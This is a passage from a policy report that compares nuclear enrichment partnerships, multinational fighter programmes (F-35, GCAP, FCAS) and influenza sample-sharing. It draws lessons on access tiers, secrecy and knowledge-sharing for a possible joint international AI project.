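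Pooling designs added to the damage, since Khan would have had fewer German designs to translate if the Germans had kept them at home, though he could still have taken the Dutch ones. None of Urenco's three members is known to have secretly used the shared know-how to build a bomb. The proliferation that did happen was through a subcontractor's employee, who took the know-how to a country outside the partnership. For a joint AI project, this suggests that security rules must cover the companies that label data, build data centers or translate documents as strictly as they cover the member governments.

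### Uranium without the technology

The countries participating in Eurodif were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Its only plant was in France and used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of very fine barriers. Only France made the barriers and knew how they worked. The other members shared in less sensitive technology and received part of the orders for ordinary equipment.

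Each member was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. Members could also see the information they needed to take part in joint decisions, so they knew about the plant's finances and output without learning enough to build another one.

Scheinman considered Eurodif the better model for preventing proliferation, because management, operation and technology all stayed with the host country. He also saw that this made it appealing only to countries that wanted a reliable supply of fuel and cared little about running a plant or learning the technology.

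Even a country that wanted only fuel could find the terms a burden. Italy took 23 percent of Eurodif but then built fewer reactors than it had expected, and it still had to accept and pay for its share of the uranium. Some Italian politicians wanted to withdraw. In 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed in principle to buy part of Italy's holding, which would reduce Italy's share to 16 percent and give Cogema a 51 percent majority. The sale would make Eurodif less multinational because one member had more uranium than it needed.

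### Iran's shares in Eurodif

Under the shah, Iran planned to build many reactors and took an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, through a company it owned jointly with France. It also lent France about $1 billion toward the plant. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government abandoned most of the nuclear program and stopped its payments. The government wanted the loan back, and when it later revived the program, it also wanted enriched uranium.

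France did not deliver any enriched uranium to Iran. The two governments argued for years over what each owed the other and settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay Iran's loan with interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding in Eurodif but received no uranium for it. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself.

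This argument is convenient for a government that may have wanted enrichment for other reasons, and Iran had stopped paying. But a member in Iran's position would understandably feel cheated. Iran had helped to finance a working enrichment plant and owned part of it, yet it could neither make the plant deliver enriched uranium nor use what it had learned to build one at home. Urenco's members were in a stronger position because they had a veto on the Joint Committee and their own plants and engineers.

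In the late 1980s, while the dispute with France was still open, Iran began to buy centrifuge designs from Khan's network. The designs were versions of the technology that Urenco, unlike Eurodif, had shared with its members. The timing does not prove that the dispute led to the purchases, and Iran was also at war with Iraq, which had its own nuclear ambitions. Even so, withholding know-how from Iran within Eurodif did not permanently prevent Iran from getting it, and the failure to deliver uranium gave Iran a public justification for its national program.

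Whether French deliveries would have prevented that program depends on why Iran pursued it. Iran might have had less reason to pay for its own plants if it mainly wanted fuel, but deliveries would not have satisfied it if it wanted the ability to make a bomb. A joint project that offers only use access can expect the same uncertainty about the motives of a member that says it needs its own model because it cannot trust the service.

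### Centrifuges that the buyer may not open

By the early 2000s diffusion was out of date, and the French nuclear company Areva wanted to replace Eurodif's plant with one that used Urenco's centrifuges. The solution was a black-box arrangement, though the governments did not use that term in their agreements. Urenco and Areva would jointly own a separate manufacturer, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which would design and build centrifuges for both. The two companies would still compete in selling enriched uranium.

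Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France approved this in a treaty signed in Cardiff on July 12, 2005 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). Areva could order as many centrifuges as it certified it needed, and ETC could not discriminate between customers in the four countries. But owning shares in ETC did not entitle a company to any classified information, so Areva could own half of the manufacturer without learning how the centrifuges worked. France, which had kept its own technology from its Eurodif partners, now accepted similar terms for its main nuclear company.

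Cleared French citizens could still see secret information if their work required it, so the separation was not absolute. Access to documents graded Confidential or higher required authorization from the person's national security agency, which had to take need-to-know into account. Citizens of other countries could see such documents only if a committee of the four governments agreed unanimously. The security annex of the Treaty of Almelo had no such rule. If it had, West Germany could have vetoed Khan's access to its designs.

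France also accepted inspections and agreed not to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs in any plant that used the centrifuges. As a nuclear-armed state, it had no general duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do either. It was apparently willing to accept limits on a civilian plant in return for better machines.

Urenco's centrifuges reached the United States under a separate agreement of 1992, whose preamble appears in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012). A first plan for a plant in Louisiana failed. In June 2006 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, licensed a plant in Eunice, New Mexico, which began operating in June 2010, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility* records that three American power companies left the partnership after the license was issued, making Urenco the sole owner. The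 United States thus got a plant on its own soil, but a European company owned it and ETC supplied the centrifuges.

### Who may learn from the machines

Running the centrifuges produces new knowledge, such as why they break down. American law treats some of this knowledge as nuclear secrets, even though the machines are European. The five governments dealt with this problem in detail in a later agreement, signed in Paris in February 2011. It covers any further American plants that use ETC's technology, but not the one in New Mexico. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012).

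Under the Paris agreement, ETC and the plants' owners may receive secret data from an American plant only if it tells them nothing new. Suppose that centrifuges in such a plant fail in an unusual way, and ETC wants the data to improve its design:

1. ETC and the owner have already given the American authorities a guide to the data they expect, based on their experience in Europe. It includes the rarest failures they have seen.
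2. An American citizen whom the NRC has approved compares the new data with the guide. If the failure is in the guide, the data can go to Europe.
3. If it is not, the data goes to the US government, which asks the European governments whether they know of anything similar. It must do this without showing them the data.
4. If they cannot show that the failure is already familiar, the United States withholds the data. The governments then discuss whether more such cases are likely and whether they need a further agreement.

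The NRC also checks a broad random sample of the data that has gone abroad, usually once a year. The governments thought new secrets would rarely turn up. But if they did, the company that designed the centrifuges might not learn why the machines had failed, even though the arrangement is meant to protect its technology.

Technology that came to the United States under the agreement could go back only to its source, either France or the three Urenco countries. The restrictions still apply after the agreement ends, for as long as the technology remains in the United States.

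These rules have had little practical use. Areva received a license for a plant in Idaho in October 2011 but later canceled the plant, and its successor Orano asked the NRC to end the license in 2018, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. In 2024 Orano chose a site in Tennessee for a new plant. World Nuclear News' *Uranium enrichers mark expansion milestones* reports that Urenco's New Mexico plant is the only commercial enrichment plant operating in North America, that Urenco is expanding it, and that Orano is extending its centrifuge plant in France.

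| Arrangement | What the member or host country gets | Who holds the secret technology |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo | Enriched uranium, plants and know-how | All three members |
| Eurodif | Enriched uranium in proportion to investment | France |
| Centrifuges for France from 2005 | Machines for its own plant | ETC and cleared staff from four countries |
| Centrifuges for New Mexico | A plant on its soil that Urenco owns | ETC and its European licensors |

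The two countries that accepted black boxes already had nuclear weapons and could enrich uranium by other means, so they had little to gain from secretly opening the machines. A country with neither would have had a much stronger motive. The arrangement also relies on centrifuges being hard to manufacture. Someone who opened one would still need a factory and special materials to copy it, and would need thousands of copies. But anyone who extracted the weights from a sealed AI system could copy them at once and run them on ordinary AI chips, so a black box for AI would have to be far more secure.

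### Know-how or a guarantee of supply

The 2005 IAEA group, whose members came from 26 countries, considered whether shared plants could persuade governments not to build their own. The group judged each option mainly by how well it would prevent proliferation and how reliably it would supply fuel. These aims can conflict, because a member state that knows how to enrich uranium depends less on suppliers but is also more able to make a bomb.

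The group listed four levels of access to technology: none, knowledge of how to operate a plant, knowledge of how to assemble and maintain its machines, and full access. More access meant a greater risk that the technology would spread. A joint plant in a country that did not already have the technology carried further risks. The host could expel the foreign staff and take over the plant, or use it as cover for a secret plant, since purchases and traces of enriched uranium would no longer look suspicious.

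The group praised both companies on these criteria. It said Urenco had shown that a multinational company could work, with governments in charge of policy and managers in charge of the business. Eurodif had reduced the risk of proliferation further by enriching in only one country. That judgment of Eurodif is fair, but Iran's experience counts against Eurodif on supply.

The group gave four reasons why a government might want its own enrichment plant. It might want to depend less on other countries, distrust suppliers after a bad experience, seek prestige and industrial benefits, or believe it could enrich more cheaply. A reliable guarantee of fuel would address the first two concerns. A government seeking prestige would need other inducements, perhaps unrelated to nuclear power, and a guarantee would not dissuade one that expected to enrich uranium for less than the market price.

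Suppliers, a group of governments or the IAEA could give the guarantee. Suppliers could promise to replace fuel that another supplier had refused to deliver. This would spread no know-how, but someone would have to pay for spare capacity, and a customer might not see much difference between one Western supplier and another. The group also considered a virtual fuel bank, in which suppliers would keep the uranium until someone needed it. It pointed out that the fuel would then be stored in the countries that anxious customers trusted least, so some of it would have to be kept elsewhere.

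Customers would probably want several suppliers, spare stocks, fair emergency prices and material that no government could block. They would also want a neutral body to decide whether they had kept their non-proliferation promises. Supplier governments were reluctant to give up their right to refuse supply, which made their guarantees doubtful. The group thought these governments should base any refusal mainly on proliferation concerns, and that the IAEA's opinion should be decisive.

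In return, customers would give up building and running enrichment plants for at least as long as the supply contract lasted. The group did not think governments would soon accept a binding rule against national plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and many countries without nuclear weapons already felt that the countries with them were not keeping their side of the bargain. Similar initiatives between 1975 and 1987 had failed, mainly because governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise in order to take part.

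The group did not systematically rank its options, because the ranking depended on too many things, including how much a country relied on nuclear power. It thought an attractive offer could win over governments that wanted secure and affordable fuel, but conceded that even a very lucrative offer might not dissuade a country determined to get a bomb.

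## Multinational fighter aircraft: the F-35, GCAP and FCAS

France and the United States accepted Urenco's centrifuges as machines they could use but not open. Most countries that buy a modern fighter are in a similar position, because much of what the aircraft does in flight depends on software they cannot read. Fighters are also so expensive that allies often develop them together. They then have to agree on who leads the design, what the others may learn from it, and who can change the aircraft afterward.

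The F-35, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth aircraft that the American company Lockheed Martin developed for the United States and eight paying allies. In the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), Britain, Italy and Japan are designing a stealth fighter that they want in service by 2035. France, Germany and Spain planned another for about 2040 as part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), but France and Germany abandoned the joint aircraft in June 2026.

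### What each level of F-35 partnership bought

The US Department of Defense offered its allies three levels of partnership in the F-35's main development phase, which began in 2001. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, records what each country promised and what it was to receive.

| Partner | Level | Contribution ($ million) | Aircraft it planned to buy | Staff in the program office | Permitted use of the program's data |
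|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 150 | 10 | Any version of the F-35 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 131 | 5 | The conventional and short-takeoff versions |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 85 | 3 | The conventional version and the older F-16 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 100 | 1 | The joint development work only |
| Australia | III | 150 | 100 | 1 | The joint development work only |
| Canada | III | 150 | 60 | 1 | The joint development work only |
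| Denmark | III | 125 | 48 | 1 | The joint development work only |
| Norway | III | 125 | 48 | 1 | The joint development work only |

Some of these contributions were not in cash. Denmark's, for example, included the use of one of its F-16s in test flights. The United States paid about $28.6 billion, or 86 percent of the cost.

Britain got the most influence for its money. It took part in the final choice of Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and the program wrote British military needs into the aircraft's requirements. One of Britain's ten staff was deputy director of the systems engineering team. Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements, and each had a single representative, who had to look after national interests while also working on a technical team.

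But Level III was cheap. For each aircraft it planned to buy, Turkey contributed $1.75 million to development, compared with $11.7 million for the United States and $13.7 million for Britain. Level III partners might have to make up some of the difference later, when they bought their aircraft. The United States promised Britain, Italy and the Netherlands that it would not add a share of development costs to the price, but the five Level III partners could only ask for the same treatment.

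Every partner paid less than the United States had wanted. The target for Britain was about $2.5 billion. When Britain said it did not have the money, American negotiators accepted less in return for concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on transfers and sales to other countries, which gave the United States more control over where the technology could go. They then lowered the other partners' targets in proportion.

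Partners also wanted work for their industries. Earlier joint programs had often guaranteed each country contracts in proportion to its payments, which transferred technology to its companies. The F-35 program instead made companies compete for contracts, to keep costs down. Partners agreed to this, but most had a clause that let them withdraw from the phase if their share of the work was unsatisfactory. Lockheed Martin signed side agreements with some governments and suppliers about the contracts they could bid for, and promised at least one foreign company a set amount of work.

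F-35 partners did not have to share cost increases. The estimated cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion after the program began in 1996, and the United States paid the difference. Eurochemic's shareholders could also refuse extra payments and still receive technical information. But the F-35 agreements covered only one phase at a time, so the United States could offer worse terms in the next phase to a partner that had refused to pay a fair share, or exclude it altogether.

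### What partners could learn

Partner countries' staff in the program office could read most of the office's unclassified documents in a shared database. This access was largely the same at every level of partnership, and some staff said it had improved after a disappointing start. Some documents were open only to Americans, and others only to members of particular technical teams. A country with ten people in the office could join more teams than a country with one, so paying more indirectly gave a country more information. Staff could also ask teams they didn't belong to for documents, unless American rules barred their release to that country.

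The permitted uses of the data were much less equal. Britain could use what it received to design, manufacture and support any version of the F-35, even in a project of its own, but not for a different fighter. Level III partners could use the data only in the joint work. The Treaty of Almelo also limited how firms could use Urenco's inventions. Such limits are easier to enforce for documents than for experience, since an engineer who has learned why a design failed will probably avoid the same mistake in the next aircraft.

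Companies needed American approval to receive technical data. The program used more than 400 export authorizations and amendments in its first phase and expected to need over 1,000 in the second. To speed this up, the State Department approved a general authorization in 2002 that let American companies share certain unclassified data with more than 200 foreign suppliers. The department processed the first agreement under it in four working days. The authorization excluded classified information and sensitive data on stealth, radar and propulsion, which would help partners most in building a rival fighter.

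The United States also faced pressure to share more. It had promised its partners aircraft as similar to its own as its disclosure policy allowed. A less capable export version would have required additional development, and the program sometimes asked for exceptions to the policy partly to avoid that cost. Some defense officials confirmed to GAO that the program's goals had influenced decisions on technology transfer. A joint AI project that planned to give its members a weaker model than the host's might face the same pressure, because it would have to test and maintain two models.

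### Why source code matters

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler then turns it into machine instructions. Someone who has only the machine instructions can run the program, but would find it very hard to work out how it works or to change it safely. The F-35 has about 8 million lines of source code, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009).

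Suppose a partner wants its F-35s to carry a missile made by its own industry. The aircraft's software has to recognize the missile, send it target data, show the pilot when it is ready, and calculate when to release it. If the partner had the source code and the right tools, its engineers could add these functions and test them at home. Without the code, the partner has to give the missile's details to the American program, pay for the work and wait its turn, and the United States could still refuse.

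A buyer without the code also cannot fully check the aircraft. Test flights could miss a hidden function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. In the British dispute over the F-35, The Washington Times (2006) wrote that the Americans could in effect have the aircraft "switched off" without warning. This was a fear, not a reported feature of the F-35, but Britain could not rule it out by testing. Even with the code, Britain would have had to review millions of lines and compile the program itself to be sure that the code matched what was in the aircraft.

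An AI model's weights are easier to modify than the F-35's software but harder to check, because a member state that read them would learn little about what the model might do in untested situations.

### Britain threatens to withdraw

The dispute peaked in March 2006, when the partners were negotiating an agreement on producing, supporting and later upgrading the F-35. Lord Drayson, the British minister for defense procurement, told the US Congress that Britain had to be able to "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft as we see fit." He would not sign without the information and technology this required. Australia took the same position, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. The Washington Times valued the British order for 150 aircraft at $21 billion.

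Tom Burbage, who managed the program at Lockheed Martin, thought the issue was more emotional than factual. He said that technology restrictions had not made work difficult for any partner's companies, and that the United States does not release such technology years in advance. Britain would not receive its aircraft until 2014. His point about timing was reasonable, but the rest did not answer Drayson, because a British company could make its parts without difficulty while the Royal Air Force still lacked what it needed to modify the finished aircraft.

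Drayson asked for a written assurance by June. On May 26, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the F-35 and so retain "operational sovereignty" over it. Their statement, published by the White House (2006), also committed both governments to protecting the aircraft's sensitive technologies. Space Daily's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), an AFP report, presented the announcement as the end of a row over computer codes. But the statement's passage on the F-35 did not mention codes or specify what the United States would hand over to give Britain these abilities.

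Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported afterward that the governments were still working out the details. At the end of the year, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government not to sign without guarantees. If they did not come by the end of the year, the committee wanted Britain to move most of its effort and money into a "Plan B" aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. This threat was not very strong, because Britain still had to develop the alternative, had spent £560 million on the program by the end of March, and was planning an aircraft carrier around the F-35.

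Drayson signed on December 12, 2006, saying he had received the necessary assurances. FlightGlobal thought the other partners were unlikely to complain once Britain had signed. According to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*, the British defense ministry defined operational sovereignty as control over essential aspects of the aircraft, such as the ability to operate, maintain and repair it and to fit it into British operations. A country could have such control without all the source code, as long as it could rely on the United States for whatever it could not do itself.

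### The code stays in the United States

In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 program's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not release the source code to any partner (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*, 2009). Instead, a US facility, probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, would develop the software, build changes into it and send upgrades to every country that flew the aircraft.

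*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010), a paper from Cranfield University in Britain, treated this as the return of a dispute that the two leaders had settled. This was a retreat if American officials had privately promised Britain the code in 2006. The published statement, however, is compatible with the American facility, as long as the facility makes the changes that Britain needs. The British defense ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident that it would continue to receive what operational sovereignty required. It did not accuse the United States of breaking its word.

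Leaving the F-35 programme would also have put Britain's other interests at risk. A treaty that would ease American arms export rules for Britain was awaiting a Senate hearing, and its benefits went far beyond the F-35. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) quotes a congressional source who warned that Britain would seem to be endangering the special relationship if it received the treaty and then rejected the F-35 over source code.

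The F-35's sales do not support the warning by Moore and colleagues that the refusal would discourage other countries from joining American-led programs. They expected these countries to ask how the United States would treat them if it treated its closest ally this way, which is a sensible concern. However, no partner left the program over the code, and countries that had never been partners later ordered the aircraft. The 2022 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* lists Finland's decision to buy 64 and Switzerland's choice of the F-35 in a competition for 36 aircraft. These countries presumably knew they would not get the code and still preferred the F-35 to the aircraft they could get elsewhere.

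### Israel's terms

In 2003, Israel was planning to join as a "security cooperation participant" rather than as one of the eight partners, and to contribute about $50 million over two phases. It would have no staff in the program office, and the information it received would be limited to updates on the aircraft, an assessment of whether the F-35 met Israeli needs, and studies on fitting Israel's own systems into it. Israel could also ask to buy a version of the aircraft. Singapore had similar terms.

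In February 2009, Major General Charles Davis, the American officer who ran the F-35 program, said that foreign customers could not install their own systems or customize the electronic warfare software, which detects enemy sensors and can feed them false information. The Israeli companies Elbit and Elta had hoped to take part in this work, and argued that Israel faced quite different threats than other customers did. This account comes from a trade report reposted on the blog Deep Blue Horizon as *JSF Secrets to Stay Secret* (2009).

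Israel eventually got its own version, the F-35I, which carries some Israeli equipment. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* reports that the ban on sharing source code covered Israel too. A supplier can accommodate a customer's equipment without sharing source code by providing fixed interfaces for it, so that the customer does not have to see or change the rest of the software. For a joint AI project, the equivalent would be a model that members could connect to their own databases and tools but could not inspect or change.

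Israel obtained this although it had no seat in the program and had paid less than half of what Denmark or Norway had promised. Its close military relationship with the United States probably mattered more than its place in the official tiers. Even if a project publishes a fee for each level of access, its most powerful member may still make private exceptions.

### Turkey's removal

Turkey was a Level III partner in the F-35 program. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made parts for the jet. Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system, and American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35 if Turkey operated both. The United States removed Turkey from the program in July 2019, soon after the first Russian equipment arrived.

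Congress then restricted the use of federal money to deliver F-35s or related equipment to Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020). In 2003 the partners other than the United States expected to buy a total of 722 aircraft. By December 2019 the projection was 538, and the loss of Turkey's 100 planned purchases probably accounts for more than half of the decrease.

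The United States was concerned that a third country could learn about the F-35 through equipment on Turkish soil, even if Turkey followed every rule on handling the program's documents. It did not accuse Turkey of copying the aircraft. An agreement on access therefore has to cover what members connect to the technology or operate next to it. For instance, if a joint AI project supplied its members with sealed hardware, it might have to object to a member installing that hardware in a data center that a rival state had built or maintained.

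Turkey, like Iran in Eurodif, paid into a joint project and did not receive the product. Turkey had more warning than Iran, because the United States had repeatedly told it not to combine the two systems. Turkey had little power to resist once the United States had decided. It had one person in the program office and no copy of anything that would let it produce the aircraft alone. The United States had to find other suppliers for the parts Turkey made.

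### GCAP and the freedom to modify

Britain and Italy, the two F-35 partners that had contributed the most, launched GCAP with Japan in 2022 and organized it very differently from the F-35. *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the main contractor and design authority is Edgewing, a company owned jointly by Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement. A design authority is responsible for an aircraft's design and for approving changes to it. For the F-35, an American company holds the equivalent knowledge under American export law, but in GCAP it belongs to a company in which all three countries have a stake.

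The three governments have also made "freedom of modification" a principle of the program, meaning that each country should be able to change its own aircraft without the others' permission. This is close to what Drayson wanted for the F-35. To use that freedom, however, a country needs the source code, test results and design data for the parts it wants to change, including parts that another partner designed, such as a radar.

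In 2025, Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, publicly complained that Britain was reluctant to share technology with its partners. He may have been seeking a better deal for Italian companies, so the complaint does not prove that Britain was breaking the agreement. Italy stayed in GCAP, and in July 2026 it joined Britain and Japan in funding the next contract.

That contract, which the governments announced on July 3, 2026, gives Edgewing £4.6 billion for 18 months of work. The company is to finish the concept and assessment phase and move ahead with the detailed design, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). An earlier contract, in April, was worth £686 million. The head of the GCAP Agency, which manages the program for the three governments, said its future had "never been more assured."

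He had reason to be relieved, because British budget problems had held up the contract for nine months. Kington (2026), in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*, reported that Britain came up with its money on the day the program's cash was due to run out. The delay had frustrated Japan, which badly wants the aircraft by 2035. In 2026, unreliable funding was apparently a more urgent threat to GCAP than withheld technology.

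Other countries may join GCAP, though all three founders would have to agree. Saudi Arabia and Canada have expressed interest, and Leonardo has suggested that Germany would be a valuable partner, according to Indian Defense News' *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (2026). Executives have said that newcomers could take part at different levels, so GCAP may end up with tiers like the F-35's below its three equal founders.

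### FCAS and the knowledge each side brought

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined them. It was a $115bn programme (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*). It was to combine a fighter with drones and a "combat cloud," a network for sharing data between aircraft and other systems. The French company Dassault, which makes the Rafale fighter, was to lead work on the new fighter, and Airbus, the main contractor for Germany, was to lead on the drones. The Spanish company Indra was also involved.

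Contracts for joint research usually distinguish the knowledge a partner brings in (background intellectual property) from the knowledge the project creates (foreground intellectual property). Partners can often agree to share what the project creates, since they all pay for it. It is harder to agree on sharing what a partner brings in, because that partner paid for it alone and may still be earning money from it.

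In practice the two are hard to separate. Suppose Dassault brings flight control software from an older aircraft, and a joint team adapts it for the new one. The contract could make the adapted parts common property. But if Airbus cannot see the original software, it owns a share of something it cannot change or use without Dassault. If Dassault hands over the original, Germany gains the results of decades of French spending and could use them in a competing aircraft after the partnership ends.

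One solution is to license the older knowledge only for the joint product, much as Urenco's members did. Even then, the partners have to trust one another not to use the knowledge elsewhere.

Leadership affects this bargain because the lead company strongly influences how the partners divide the design. It can keep the parts that depend on its own knowledge and give partners parts that reveal little. A partner therefore has more reason to contest the leadership if it doubts it will receive the leader's knowledge, and the leader has more reason to keep control if it fears losing that knowledge.

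Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, a Romanian report based partly on Euronews, lists disputes between Dassault and Airbus over control of the FCAS program, access to advanced technology, intellectual property and the division of revenue. It cites the German broadcaster ZDF for the claim that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information. Since most patents are public documents, the refusal presumably concerned licenses and the unpublished knowledge behind the inventions. Dassault believed it could develop a whole fighter and wanted to be the main manufacturer, while Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership.

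Germany argued that the existing agreements gave both sides an equal part, while Dassault claimed a considerably larger share of the work, according to Soha's *Tranh chấp giữa Dassault và Airbus khiến tiêm kích FCAS chính thức*, a Vietnamese report that draws on German views. Much of the available detail favors the German account. In Dassault's view, Airbus was asking for knowledge but could not contribute anything as valuable to the fighter in return.

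The governments also needed different aircraft. In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that France wanted a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and that Germany did not currently need one. President Macron's office answered that these needs had been part of the project from the start, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). Airbus offered to support two separate fighters. Separate fighters would have required the companies to share less knowledge, but would also have removed much of the saving from working together.

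Merz and Macron made a last attempt at a compromise in March. On June 8, 2026, their governments announced they were giving up the joint fighter because the companies could not agree. Macron's office said the German authorities saw no way to put further pressure on the companies. Rose (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, also attributed the failure to industrial rivalry. The split came eight years after Airbus and Dassault shook hands on the project at the Berlin air show (Aviation Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, 2026). Merz suggested continuing with the combat cloud, which connects different aircraft and so requires less agreement on how to build any one of them.

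Germany has yet to choose a replacement. In October 2026 Airbus was pressing the German and Spanish governments to decide soon, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* (2026). The same month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a place in GCAP. In November the German defense minister, Boris Pistorius, said he expected a decision by the end of March 2027. He described two options in finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026): joining GCAP, or having Airbus develop an aircraft for the early 2040s with other European partners. He worried that German participation could delay GCAP by more than its members would accept.

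If Germany joins, it will face the problem of brought-in knowledge again. The founders, Britain, Italy and Japan, would bring to the new partnership all the knowledge they have created together since 2022. They could ask Germany to pay for a share of it, or offer German companies work that does not require it.

### Partners that built their own fighters

GCAP is the clearest case of F-35 partners developing another stealth fighter. Britain had the widest rights to the F-35's data, and BAE Systems was one of Lockheed Martin's main collaborators, so British engineers must have learned a good deal from the program. But Britain was allowed to use the data only for the F-35, and there is no public evidence that it used the data in GCAP. Britain and Italy also had experience from developing the Eurofighter Typhoon with Germany and Spain, and Japan, GCAP's third member, was not one of the eight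 partners that developed the F-35.

The limits on access may have done more than shared knowledge to make GCAP attractive. Britain and Italy accepted American control of the F-35's software, then chose a program in which each country is supposed to be free to modify its aircraft. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with other motives. The British government also wants to support an industry that it says employs 4,500 people on the program, and the partners hope to export the aircraft. Britain also still plans to buy more F-35s, with £2.2 billion for them in the same plan that funds GCAP.

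Turkey is also developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. Turkey started the project about a decade before its removal from the F-35 program, so the removal cannot have been the original reason for it, though it made a national aircraft more urgent. As a Level III partner, Turkey had fairly narrow access, and a manufacturer learns less from making parts to another company's design than from designing the aircraft. The Kaan flew with American engines, so the United States could exclude Turkey from the F-35 and still have some influence over the Kaan.

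Most F-35 partners have not built a fighter of their own. They accepted unequal votes and software they could not read because they wanted a very capable aircraft and could not easily produce one. Even Germany, which has a much larger aerospace industry than most of them, cannot develop a fighter alone, according to Pistorius. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the program over its ability to use and adapt the aircraft, and promises of that ability were enough to keep it in.

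Dassault and Airbus had more difficulty agreeing, because each wanted to remain able to design fighters. A similar conflict could arise in a joint AI project among companies that already train leading models. Each would bring methods it had developed at its own expense, and an agreement to share the new model would not settle whether its partners could learn those methods.

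## Influenza research: sharing hazardous findings only with those who need them

In 2011 and 2012, governments and scientists argued about a hazardous finding, whereas the nuclear and aircraft partners had argued mostly about technology that a member could use or copy. Two research groups had shown that a deadly bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Countries where the virus circulated needed to know what to look for, but the same details might help someone start a pandemic. An American advisory board proposed giving the details only to people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody managed to set up a way of doing this.

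### What countries got for their virus samples

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need to know which strains are spreading. For about 50 years, countries had sent samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). These laboratories analyzed new viruses every year, most of them from Asia, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. The results guided vaccine development. No treaty required countries to send samples or guaranteed them vaccines in return. *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes the network as largely informal and based on trust.

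That trust weakened after 2003, when the bird flu H5N1 reappeared and spread to more countries. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it died. Governments began to consider stockpiling vaccines before a pandemic started, and some asked whether the network was fair to the countries that supplied the viruses.

In late 2006, Indonesia decided to stop sharing its H5N1 samples, and it withheld them for most of 2007. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that developing countries supplied viruses for free and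 then could not afford the products made from them.

Indonesia claimed it owned the samples and could set conditions for their use, an argument it borrowed from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over genetic resources on their territory. Fidler finds the comparison weak, because that treaty protects resources that countries want to conserve, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1. The United States argued that withholding samples would violate WHO's revised health regulations, which took effect in June 2007. But those regulations require countries to share "public health information" and do not mention samples, so Indonesia had a reasonable legal case.

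Indonesia's practical position was even stronger, because H5N1 had hit the country hard and WHO could not track the virus properly without Indonesian samples. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help Indonesia and five other developing countries make and stockpile vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. In May WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for prompt sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, but governments did not agree on permanent terms until 2011.

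The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on sharing pathogens, describes the framework's two standard contracts. One covers samples that move between laboratories in the WHO network. The other is a binding agreement between WHO and any outside body that receives a sample from the network, such as a vaccine company. These outside recipients commit to sharing benefits, which can include vaccines, antiviral drugs and help with setting up local production.

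These contracts apply to physical samples. The framework also deals with genetic sequence data, but it does not count them as biological materials, so the contracts do not cover them. A company that could work from a published sequence might therefore not need to sign a contract. Indonesia had won better terms for the material it supplied, but the framework gave it much less control over information that others derived from that material.

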